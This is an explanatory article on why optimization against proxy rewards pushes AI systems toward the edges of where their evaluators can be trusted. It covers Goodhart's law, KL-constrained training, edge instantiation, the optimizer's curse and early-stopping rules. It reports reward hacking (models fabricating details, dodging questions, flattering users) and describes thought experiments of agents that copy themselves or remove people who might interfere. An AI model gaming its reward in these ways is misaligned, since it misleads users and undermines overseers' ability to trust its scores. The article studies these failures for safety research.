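# Why optimization pressure pushes AI systems toward the edges of their trusted region

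## What is optimized, and where its score can be trusted

Developers of AI systems usually use a search procedure to find the behavior they want instead of writing it out. The system does something, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Chatbots, game-playing programs and coding agents all get part of their training this way. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and the two are seldom identical. They usually match for ordinary behavior, where somebody has checked the score, but may not match elsewhere. A weak search stays mostly within this ordinary range, while a strong one tends to end at its edge or past it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, statistics and AI safety have tried to explain why, and have proposed quite different ways of limiting the search.

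### A language model and its grader

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran a small version of the process in which every part can be inspected. They first trained language models of one to two billion parameters to imitate example conversations. This produced a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. This first policy is called the reference policy (or "base policy" in some papers) because all later training starts from it and stays tied to it.

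The researchers' true objective was good answers, but nobody can measure that directly at the scale required for training. One run of this experiment had about 300,000 responses to grade. So they built an evaluator, in this case a reward model, which is a language model that learns from pairs of responses to predict which one is better. Its score is the proxy that training pushes up. In other systems, the evaluator is a test suite, a value estimate or a human judge.

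To see what the proxy missed, the researchers also needed a stand-in for the true objective. They averaged the scores of two larger reward models and called the result the gold reward. The figures below depend on how well the gold reward matches the true objective, and independent language-model judges agreed with it on about 86% of pairs.

Training ran for 600 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and the evaluator scored them. An update then made high-scoring answers more likely, with a small penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Optimization pressure is the strength of this selection for high scores. It increases with more steps or a weaker penalty. In best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it increases with n.

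The proxy score rose throughout, but the gold reward stopped rising partway through, at step 370 in the first run. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward, depending on the combination of policy and evaluator. There was little overoptimization in the strict sense, where the proxy still rises while the true objective falls, since the gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

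The behavior that filled the gap depended on the evaluator. When asked about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels, towns and similar things, policies trained against an evaluator built on Qwen made up details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against one built on Llama left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The reference policies already made up details in 83% and 95% of cases, so invention increased much less than failure to answer, which rose from 10% and 21%. Both behaviors are reward hacking, because they earn high proxy scores while failing the true objective. The two evaluators had the same accuracy, 79.8%, on pairs held back from their training, so that figure could not have been used to predict the difference in behavior.

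*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same testbed, measured how much formatting affects the proxy score. Stripping headers, bold type and list markers from 18,537 responses, while leaving every other character in place, lowered the score by almost half a standard deviation.

Commercial systems have had the same problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals. The new model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its standard evaluations and its trial with a small group of users had both given good results. OpenAI's *Where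 the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more harmless case. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The habit then spread to conversations in which nobody had asked for that personality.

### The trusted region and three kinds of edge

The trusted region is the range of behavior over which the evaluator's scores track the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy in a related way, as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. This definition doesn't guarantee that the two correlate on behavior the base policy seldom or never produces.

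Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured where the score can be trusted in one language-model setup. They collected responses that a policy wrote during training and sorted them by whether the proxy reward model's training data supported every token. They then paired these responses with ones that the initial model had written to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy picked the same winner as a gold model. It did so in 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where chance would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. The score is much less reliable outside the training data, but it is also wrong about one time in four inside the data, and its reliability seems to fall gradually rather than at a sharp border.

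"The edge" can mean any of three different limits, and a traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues use helps distinguish them. In the simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes, and they reward average speed.

- There is a limit to what is possible: engines and roads allow only so much speed. (In the language-model case, a policy that invents details in 100% of probes has reached this limit.)
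- There is a limit to the data behind the evaluator. Speed went with short commutes in ordinary human driving, and ordinary human driving is all that the designers had in mind when they picked it.
- There are limits that designers impose, such as a speed limit, a cap on the length of a response or a penalty on drift.

The optimized cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, while the drivers on the ramps stayed stuck. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp for good, so the policy had gone outside the range of the data. It had not crossed the physical limit or the speed limit, since stopping on a ramp is physically easy and isn't speeding.

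The edge of the data is also the only limit that gives no signal when the search reaches it. At a physical limit the search runs out of room, and at an imposed one a rule blocks or penalizes the next step, but past the edge of the data the score keeps rising. Designers therefore try to place an imposed limit inside the edge of the data, which is hard when they cannot tell where that edge is. Dai and colleagues point out that the usual penalty measures distance from the initial policy and does not account for where the reward model's data lie.

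The edge of the data is only the best available estimate of where the trusted region ends. An evaluator may generalize somewhat beyond its data, but it may also fail on familiar behavior, as the invented novels and towns show. The prompts in that experiment rarely asked about things that do not exist, and the Qwen-based evaluator already scored inventions above honest uncertainty in the reference policies' own answers, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations. On such questions, the reference policy was outside the trusted region before optimization began.

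### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Most proposals for restraint need a number for the distance between a new policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_0$. The usual choice is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of new to old probabilities, taken under the new policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a policy can do one of two things, and training raises the probability of the rarer one from 1% to 10%. The divergence is then 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99), or about 0.14 nats. By comparison, best-of-n moves a policy by at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats, or about 4.5 nats for the best of 256 responses.

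The chi-squared divergence averages the plain ratio instead of its logarithm, and subtracts one:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1$$

For the same move from 1% to 10%, the chi-squared divergence is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.909 − 1, or about 0.82. The two measures differ much more when the behavior was very rare to begin with. If training raises a behavior's probability from 0.01% to 10%, the KL divergence is about 0.60, four times as large as for the move from 1%. The chi-squared divergence is about 100, more than 120 times as large.

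Both formulas, as they stand, compare single choices. An agent that acts over many steps can make almost the same choices as before and still end up somewhere else, and the occupancy measure captures this. It records how often a policy visits each state $s$ and takes each action $a$ there, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

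In a simple example, an agent starts on its task, may leave it at any step, and never returns. The reference policy leaves with probability 1% per step and the new policy with probability 10%, so each decision differs by the same 0.14 nats as before. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted share of time off task rises from about 8% to about 47%. This build-up doesn't happen for a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that comparing occupancy measures is then equivalent to comparing choices.

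These distances also define the trust region, which is different from the trusted region despite the similar name. A trust region limits how far a single training update may move a policy, usually in KL divergence from the policy before the update. The limit is measured from the latest policy and doesn't depend on the evaluator's data, so a series of updates can each stay within a tight trust region and still take the policy out of the trusted region. For example, 25 updates that each multiply a behavior's odds by 1.1 are enough to produce the earlier rise from 1% to 10%, and none of them moves the policy by as much as 0.0005 nats.

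### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. This idea, known as Goodhart's law, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this effect from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy affected by Goodhart's law improves at its training task, even on new prompts, but that task doesn't quite match the intended one.

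Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the regularity can collapse.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise that happens to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. The players are good, but not as good as the coach would expect from their height.

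In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design range.

In the causal case, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured overoptimization in language models, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.

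In the adversarial case, another agent with its own goals games the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their experiments, because they judged their models too weak for it, and they warned that their results might not carry over to stronger models.

Only the extremal variant involves leaving the trusted region. The others can cause harm inside it, and in practice the four mix. Demski and Garrabrant expect them to appear in a rough order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They find the extremal variant especially worrying because it may come with little or no warning. The proxy can look sound throughout weak optimization, then fail once the search is strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases.

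### Five views of what could hold the search back

Researchers disagree about how to keep optimized behavior where its score can be trusted. Supporters of quantilization would have a system choose at random among the better options in a known range of behavior instead of taking the single best-scoring one. With language models, the common practice is to keep maximizing the score but penalize distance from known behavior. In offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try things out, researchers favor pessimism, which means scoring each option by a low estimate of its value and lowering that estimate further when there is less evidence about the option. Trust-region methods take small steps and measure again after each one. Some researchers would instead improve the evaluator so that its scores are reliable over a wider range.

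Two disagreements recur in all five. The first is about whether staying close to known behavior offers any protection, and the second is about whether restraint is worth the lost performance, in both current and stronger systems.

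## Why the best-scoring option tends to lie at an edge

All five views start from the assumption that a strong search drifts toward extremes. Much of the reason is geometric, and an example with two variables is enough to show it.

Suppose a system must divide ten hours between two tasks, with x hours for the first and y for the second, so x + y = 10. The designers want both tasks done. The true value of a split is √(xy), which is highest when the hours are equal and zero when either task gets none. The proxy is x + 0.9y, which weights the tasks almost equally.

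| Hours (x, y) | Proxy, x + 0.9y | True value, √(xy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 5) | 9.5 | 5 |
| (7, 3) | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| (9, 1) | 9.9 | 3 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |

Every hour moved from the second task to the first adds the same 0.1 to the proxy, so the search continues until it reaches (10, 0). The proxy rises by about 5%, but all of the true value is lost. The outcome is also sensitive to the weights. If the second task had a weight of 1.1 instead of 0.9, the search would have ended at (0, 10).

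### Corners, extreme points and an exception

The same thing happens with any number of variables. A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube. Every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. If the score is linear, the score at that point is the same weighted average of the corners' scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So no point in the region can score higher than the best corner, though other points may tie with it.

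A region with a curved boundary may have no corners, but it does have extreme points, which don't lie between two other points of the region. On a disc, these are the points on the rim. Bauer's maximum principle extends the result to such regions and to convex scores, for which the score at an average of two points is never above the average of their scores. A convex, continuous score on a convex region that is compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary space) reaches its maximum at some extreme point.

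The argument does not apply to concave scores, which curve the other way. These scores have diminishing returns, so the first hour on a task earns more credit than the tenth. Suppose the designers make the same mistake about the weights, but the proxy is √x + 0.9√y. The best split is now about 5.5 hours to 4.5, and the true value there is 4.97, less than 1% below its peak, whereas the same mistake was ruinous under a linear score.

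Concavity allows a peak inside the region but doesn't guarantee one. If the designers leave out the second task, the proxy is √x, which is concave but still highest at the edge, x = 10.

### Why the search settles on the limit

Designers who notice the problem might cap the first task at seven hours. The search then ends at (7, 3), on the cap. A cap of twelve hours would make no difference. Mathematicians call the seven-hour cap binding and the twelve-hour cap non-binding.

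A limit always binds if the score is concave (linear scores included) and every point with the maximum score lies outside the limit. A concave score starts to rise immediately along a straight line from any point strictly inside the limit to a peak outside it. A short enough step along that line stays within the limit and scores higher, so no point strictly inside can be the best. If the score isn't concave, the limit may not bind, because a lower peak inside it may score higher than every point on the boundary.

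Suppose the designers think the proxy is reliable up to about eight hours and set the cap at seven as a safety margin. The optimized system will operate at the full seven hours. If the proxy is reliable only up to six, every fully optimized result falls outside the trusted region, even though most of the permitted splits lie within it.

A penalty, unlike a cap, changes the shape of the score. Subtracting 0.05(x − 5)² from the linear proxy makes it concave and moves its peak to x = 6, where the true value is 4.9. If the penalty is a fifth as strong, the peak is back at x = 10. In reinforcement learning, penalties on the randomness of a policy or on its KL divergence have a similar effect. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats such problems as a linear program (a linear score over a polytope) with an added convex penalty.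 How well a penalty protects depends on its strength and on what it measures.

### Edge instantiation

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) applied this reasoning to AI systems much more capable than those of the time. He claims that for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring way to achieve the goal will be a strange extreme, and may not even be an instance of what they had in mind.

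One of his examples comes from an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to train AI systems to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. A system that maximizes the number of smiles can fit in more by making each one smaller, so the result is an extreme case every time. The ambiguity of "smile" is part of the problem, but ambiguity alone might lead a system to pick a case that is odd but not extreme.

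In another example, someone tells an agent to fill a cauldron, and it floods the building because more water scores higher. The designers then forbid the agent from moving more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents to move the water. Yudkowsky expects this pattern to recur, with each prohibition moving the maximum to a new edge. Geometrically, such a prohibition is another limit that cuts a corner off a polytope, which creates new corners.

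An agent may still take extreme actions when its goal can be fully satisfied. Suppose it scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. It can raise the *probability* of success, say from 99.9% to 99.99%, by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. Yudkowsky also considers an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold. Flooding the building passes the threshold too, and if any step in the agent's planning ranks the acceptable plans by some other measure, the agent may favor an extreme one.

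Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described a more general version. When the objective depends on only some of the variables, he wrote, a system that optimizes it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People may care about some of those variables. In Yudkowsky's example, maximizing human safety would drive human freedom to zero.

The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether this holds when the objective asks for something ordinary. A system that has to make as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the world, but one that has to make exactly 15 could apparently just do its job. The post concludes that even this target is risky in an uncertain world. If v is the number of widgets and the score is −(v − 15)², the expected score is

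$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(v-15)^2\right]=-\mathrm{Var}(v)-\left(\mathbb{E}[v]-15\right)^2$$

Ordinary work is enough to optimize the second term. The first term improves as the variance of v falls, so the system gains from building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers and removing anyone who might interfere. Although the score is concave and peaks at a normal value of v, maximizing it pushes the variance of v toward zero, which is an edge.

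These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky presents the resistance to patches as a hypothesis. He also states two premises, that a capable system doesn't automatically aim at what its designers meant and that human values are too complex to write down in full. If either premise fails, the highest-scoring plan might be a good one. He expects the problem to be much milder in weak systems, which cannot find the extreme plans. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes this last point, giving conditions under which random behavior is safe but a very capable optimizer of a fixed outcome-based proxy leads to catastrophe.

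Yudkowsky sees three possible solutions: a goal that covers everything people value, an optimizer that doesn't push to extremes at any stage of its planning, or a system that avoids large effects on the world. He allows that there may be others no one has thought of yet.

### Proxies that leave something out

Russell's "often" should be qualified, because optimization pushes a variable to an extreme when the variable competes with the objective for something scarce, as the second task competes with the first for hours. If a variable has no connection with the objective, optimization doesn't push it in any particular direction.

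Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized this condition and proved theorems about it in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and increasing any of them uses more of a limited supply of resources. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes. The system increases the proxy step by step, staying within the resource limit, until it can increase it no further.

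Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If some omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the process would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem covers the cases where it isn't, under the condition that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy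 can be fully optimized while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

Diminishing returns, along with some technical requirements, are enough to satisfy the condition. Diminishing returns in the proxy kept a balanced split attractive, but in the true utility they make neglect harmful. Each further sacrifice of an omitted attribute reduces true utility by at least as much as the last, while the attributes that gain from it add less and less.

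Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy in the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, an equal split gives 5 of each and a total of 20, while the best split for the proxy gives 7.07 of each measured attribute, none of the others, and a total of 14.1.

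The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that cutting an omitted attribute always frees something for the measured ones, but real attributes can also support one another. If users leave a site when its community turns hostile, lower well-being means lower ad revenue, so maximizing revenue gives some reason to protect well-being. The theorems also assume complete optimization and don't show how much of the damage comes early.

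Two changes to the model restore the gains. In the first, the system holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, so any increase in a suitably chosen proxy also increases utility. This is hard to arrange, since the designers would need to protect a long list of things they haven't named. In the second, people keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. Utility then rises over small enough steps, as long as the system wastes nothing. If it might be wasteful, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee, because in the worst case it could destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy.

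Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion from similar assumptions. A system divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluator covers only some of them. But here the system's behavior also reflects the designers' real priorities to some degree, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far it follows the evaluator instead. Wang and Huang prove that aspects outside the evaluation never get more effort than they should. If the returns to the first bit of effort are unlimited, every aspect gets some effort. Otherwise, the system may abandon some aspects completely.

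For example, suppose two aspects matter equally, the evaluator covers only one and weights it correctly, and quality grows with the square root of effort. With ten units of effort and λ = 0.5, the covered aspect gets 8 units and the other gets 2, for a true value of 4.24, compared with 4.47 for an equal split. With λ = 0.9, the split is 9.9 to 0.1 and the true value falls to 3.46. Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as inevitable. Some distortion is inevitable in their model, but its size can vary greatly, since their theorem allows both a 5% loss, as with λ = 0.5, and a total loss.

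### The same geometry in reinforcement learning

So far the scores have been simple formulas. A learned reward model is a huge neural network, and its scores may rise and fall in complicated ways as a response changes, so it isn't obvious that results about linear scores apply. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard result to show that they do, at least for tasks with finitely many states and actions. The expected return of a policy is its average total reward, with later rewards discounted. In terms of the occupancy measure, it is

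$$J_R(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The return is a sum of the rewards, weighted by how often the policy collects each one. It is linear in those frequencies, however complicated R is as a function of states and actions.

The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that its corners are exactly the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. So for any reward, at least one deterministic policy is optimal. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the optimal policy is to always give the top-scoring response, unless several responses tie.

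These corners are limits of what is possible, but they can also lie near or beyond the edge of the evaluator's data. A reference policy that varies its choices lies inside the polytope, so data collected from it will usually provide less information about behavior near a distant corner.

Karwowski and colleagues then follow a policy from the interior to a corner. They assume that training roughly follows the path along which the proxy rises fastest per unit of distance. How the true reward changes depends on the angle between the two rewards, treated as directions in the space that contains the polytope. If the angle is 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies the same way, but if it is 90 degrees, a step directly along the proxy leaves the true reward unchanged.

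A small example shows both stages. The region is a rectangle that extends two units to the left and right of the starting point and one unit above and below it. The proxy rises by 1 for each unit to the right and by 3 for each unit up. The true reward also rises by 3 for each unit up, but falls by 1 for each unit to the right. The directions in which the two increase fastest are about 37 degrees apart.

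In the interior, the steepest path for the proxy goes one unit right for every three up. The true reward also rises along this path, because the angle between the two gradients is below 90 degrees. The path meets the top side a third of a unit to the right of the start, where the proxy is 3.33 and the true reward is 2.67. The policy can't move further up, but the proxy still rises to the right, so the path follows the top side to the corner. There the proxy is 5, and the true reward has fallen to 1.

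After the path turns along a side, the true reward can fall only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that side. In the example, the second angle is 18 degrees, so the true reward would not have fallen anywhere along the path if the proxy had been within 18 degrees of it. With more dimensions, the path may turn many times. The proxy becomes harder to raise at each turn, which means that it points more nearly straight at the boundary. The true reward therefore becomes more likely to fall as optimization pressure increases.

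Even a close proxy can lead to a bad choice, because some regions are very flat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a task with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with zero reward. From there it can pass through an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1, to a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state for a long time. The best policy always moves on to the next state. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20. The agent then does best on the proxy by staying in the intermediate state forever, where its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

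No policy can visit the goal often, so the polytope is a low, wide triangle, and both the true reward and the perpendicular to the triangle's long upper side point almost straight up. A slight tilt in the reward is enough to move the optimum from the best corner to the worst. Learning rewards from people's choices could easily introduce such a tilt. People often choose a step for what it leads to, but a common way of learning rewards treats that choice as evidence that the step is good in itself.

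### How often the true reward falls

To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small tasks. Some were grids to cross, including one type with a cliff along the bottom, and others were trees or random networks of up to 512 states. For each task, they drew two random rewards. One was the true reward, and they mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. They then computed policies for each proxy at 27 levels of optimization pressure and recorded the true reward at each level.

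This gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its earlier peak. The drops seem to have been small on average. In a separate set of runs on random networks, where only the number of states varied, the fitted average drop, including runs without one, was below 3% of the range between the worst and best policies. Drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, as the geometry predicts. The number of states made no significant difference.

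The 19.3% rate describes this collection of tasks, and there is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. Random rewards on small grids are not much like a language model's rewards, and these proxies had no learned errors for a search to find. The true reward can also level off far below its maximum without ever falling, so a run with no drop may still have a poor result. Still, most imperfect proxies in the experiment caused no drop in true reward, even under very strong optimization. Optimizing a linear score normally ends at a corner, and that corner is often acceptable.

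### Stopping before the turn

The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but are confident that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which the next step satisfies

$$\frac{J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert R_{\mathrm{proxy}}\rVert$$

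Here $\eta$ is the occupancy measure without the factor $1-\gamma$, and $R_{\mathrm{proxy}}$ includes only the part of the reward that affects how policies rank. The left side is the gain in proxy for each unit of distance. Once it falls below the threshold, at least one reward within the angle θ would get worse with the next step. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has this inequality reversed, and would keep training exactly where the corollary says to stop.)

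In the rectangle, the threshold is 0.6 × 3.16, or about 1.9. The proxy gains 3.16 per unit on the way up but only 1 per unit along the top, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the true reward is highest on that path.

The rule is cautious by design, so it can forgo reward. Another possible true reward lies 37 degrees from the proxy on the other side, rising by 2.6 for each unit to the right and by 1.8 for each unit up. This reward is also 2.67 at the turn, but it would reach 7 at the corner. The designers cannot tell which of the two rewards is the true one, so the rule gives up more than half of the available reward in one case to prevent a loss in the other.

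In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but the average loss was between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of task. The average loss was lowest on random networks, where half the runs lost about 0.1% or less, and highest on the grids with a cliff, where the typical run lost over 40%. Some runs ended with more true reward than they would have without the rule, because they avoided a large drop. Losses were generally smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

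The researchers knew both the true reward and the proxy, so they could calculate the angle between them. Designers would have to estimate it, for instance by having experts judge a sample of behavior. An estimate that is too high makes training stop too soon, and one that is too low can, in the worst case, remove the protection entirely. The researchers also sketch a version of the rule that improves the proxy whenever training would otherwise stop. If the proxy's error shrinks to zero, this procedure ends at the policy that is best for the true reward.

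## How hard selection finds the evaluator's mistakes

A strong search tends to end at an edge because of geometry, and the score there is likely to be too high because selection favors errors that raise the score. A harder search finds larger errors of this kind. This statistical effect is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Suppose an analyst makes unbiased estimates of the value of several projects, and a company picks the project with the highest estimate. The errors for any given project average out to zero, but the company should still expect its pick to be worth less than estimated, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

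*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which several options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of three estimates is 0.85 and the highest of ten is 1.54. The same calculation for 1,000 options gives 3.24. The chosen option is still worth zero, so all of this apparent value is error. The error grows slowly, only about doubling when the number of options rises from ten to 1,000.

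The curse does not depend on normal errors, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_i-\mu_i\;\ge\;V_i-\mu_j\;\ge\;V_j-\mu_j$$

because no option is worth more than j and no estimate is higher than that of i. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error for j averages zero. The average error for the chosen option therefore can't be below zero.

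The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the company picks the best one 73% of the time. (The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) If the options are worth −3, 0 and 3, the expected disappointment is only 0.07.

Shared errors also weaken the curse, because only errors that differ between responses can change which one is selected. For example, an evaluator that scores every response one point too high still ranks them correctly.

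### Why ordinary noise cannot make quality fall

When every option is worth the same, selection can find nothing but error. Real responses differ in quality, so selection finds some of each. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a formula for the split. Suppose the quality X and the error Z are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Among responses with a proxy score of s, the average quality is

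$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When quality and the evaluator's error have equal variances, half of any gain in proxy score is, on average, a gain in quality. If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 10 responses has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. The highest-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29. Going from 10 responses to 1,000 roughly doubles both the average quality and the amount by which the score overstates it.

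A noisier evaluator reduces the share of the gain in score that is real. If the error has nine times the variance of the quality, a tenth of the gain is real. Normally distributed errors that are equally large everywhere can therefore waste most of the optimization, but they can't make quality fall. Quality can fall if, for example, the errors are heavy-tailed or grow with distance from the evaluator's data.

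If the evaluator's errors are larger on unfamiliar responses, that alone can make selection favor worse responses. Suppose 99% of the reference policy's responses resemble the evaluator's training data and 1% do not. In both groups, quality has the same standard normal distribution and the error is still zero on average, but the error's standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar responses and 3 for unfamiliar ones. Best-of-n would pick an unfamiliar response with a score of 4 over a familiar one with a score of 2. By the formula above, the unfamiliar response has an expected quality of only 0.4, compared with 1.6 for the familiar one.

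| Responses drawn | Average proxy score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

As the number of draws rises from 10 to 10,000, the winner goes from nearly always familiar to nearly always unfamiliar, and most of its score is then error. The proxy score rises throughout, but the quality peaks and then falls by more than half. The fall ends in this example because a higher score is still a weak sign of quality among unfamiliar responses. Quality would keep falling only if the errors kept growing or the unfamiliar responses were worse on average.

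Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior expectation about the option's value. In this example, familiar scores would be multiplied by 0.8 and unfamiliar ones by 0.1 before being compared. They prove that choosing by these corrected estimates removes the curse. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. A reward model's designers would need to know how large its errors are on responses unlike any in its training data, where they have the least evidence.

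### How pressure makes rare responses common

In the example, 1% of responses fell outside the familiar range. How far a search goes beyond that range depends on the optimization pressure, and we can calculate it using the KL divergence.

Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution. Designers allow a new policy to move at most K nats away. Of all the policies within that budget, the one with the highest average score multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\lambda s}$, where s is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This moves the whole bell curve to the right by λ and leaves its shape unchanged. The KL divergence between the old and new curves is λ²/2, so a budget of K nats allows an average score of

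$$\lambda=\sqrt{2K}$$

At 2 nats, the average score is 2, which about 1 in 44 reference responses reaches. At 8 nats, the average is 4, which only about 1 in 30,000 reaches. If an evaluator was trained on 100,000 of the reference policy's responses, about three of them would have scored that high. After optimization to 8 nats, half of the responses do. Most of the responses the evaluator now grades are of a kind that its training hardly covered.

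OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a policy that samples from the reference policy until it gets a response in some chosen set. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is −ln p, where p is the reference policy's probability of producing a response in that set. A KL budget of eight nats therefore lets a policy always do something that the reference policy did about once in 3,000 responses.

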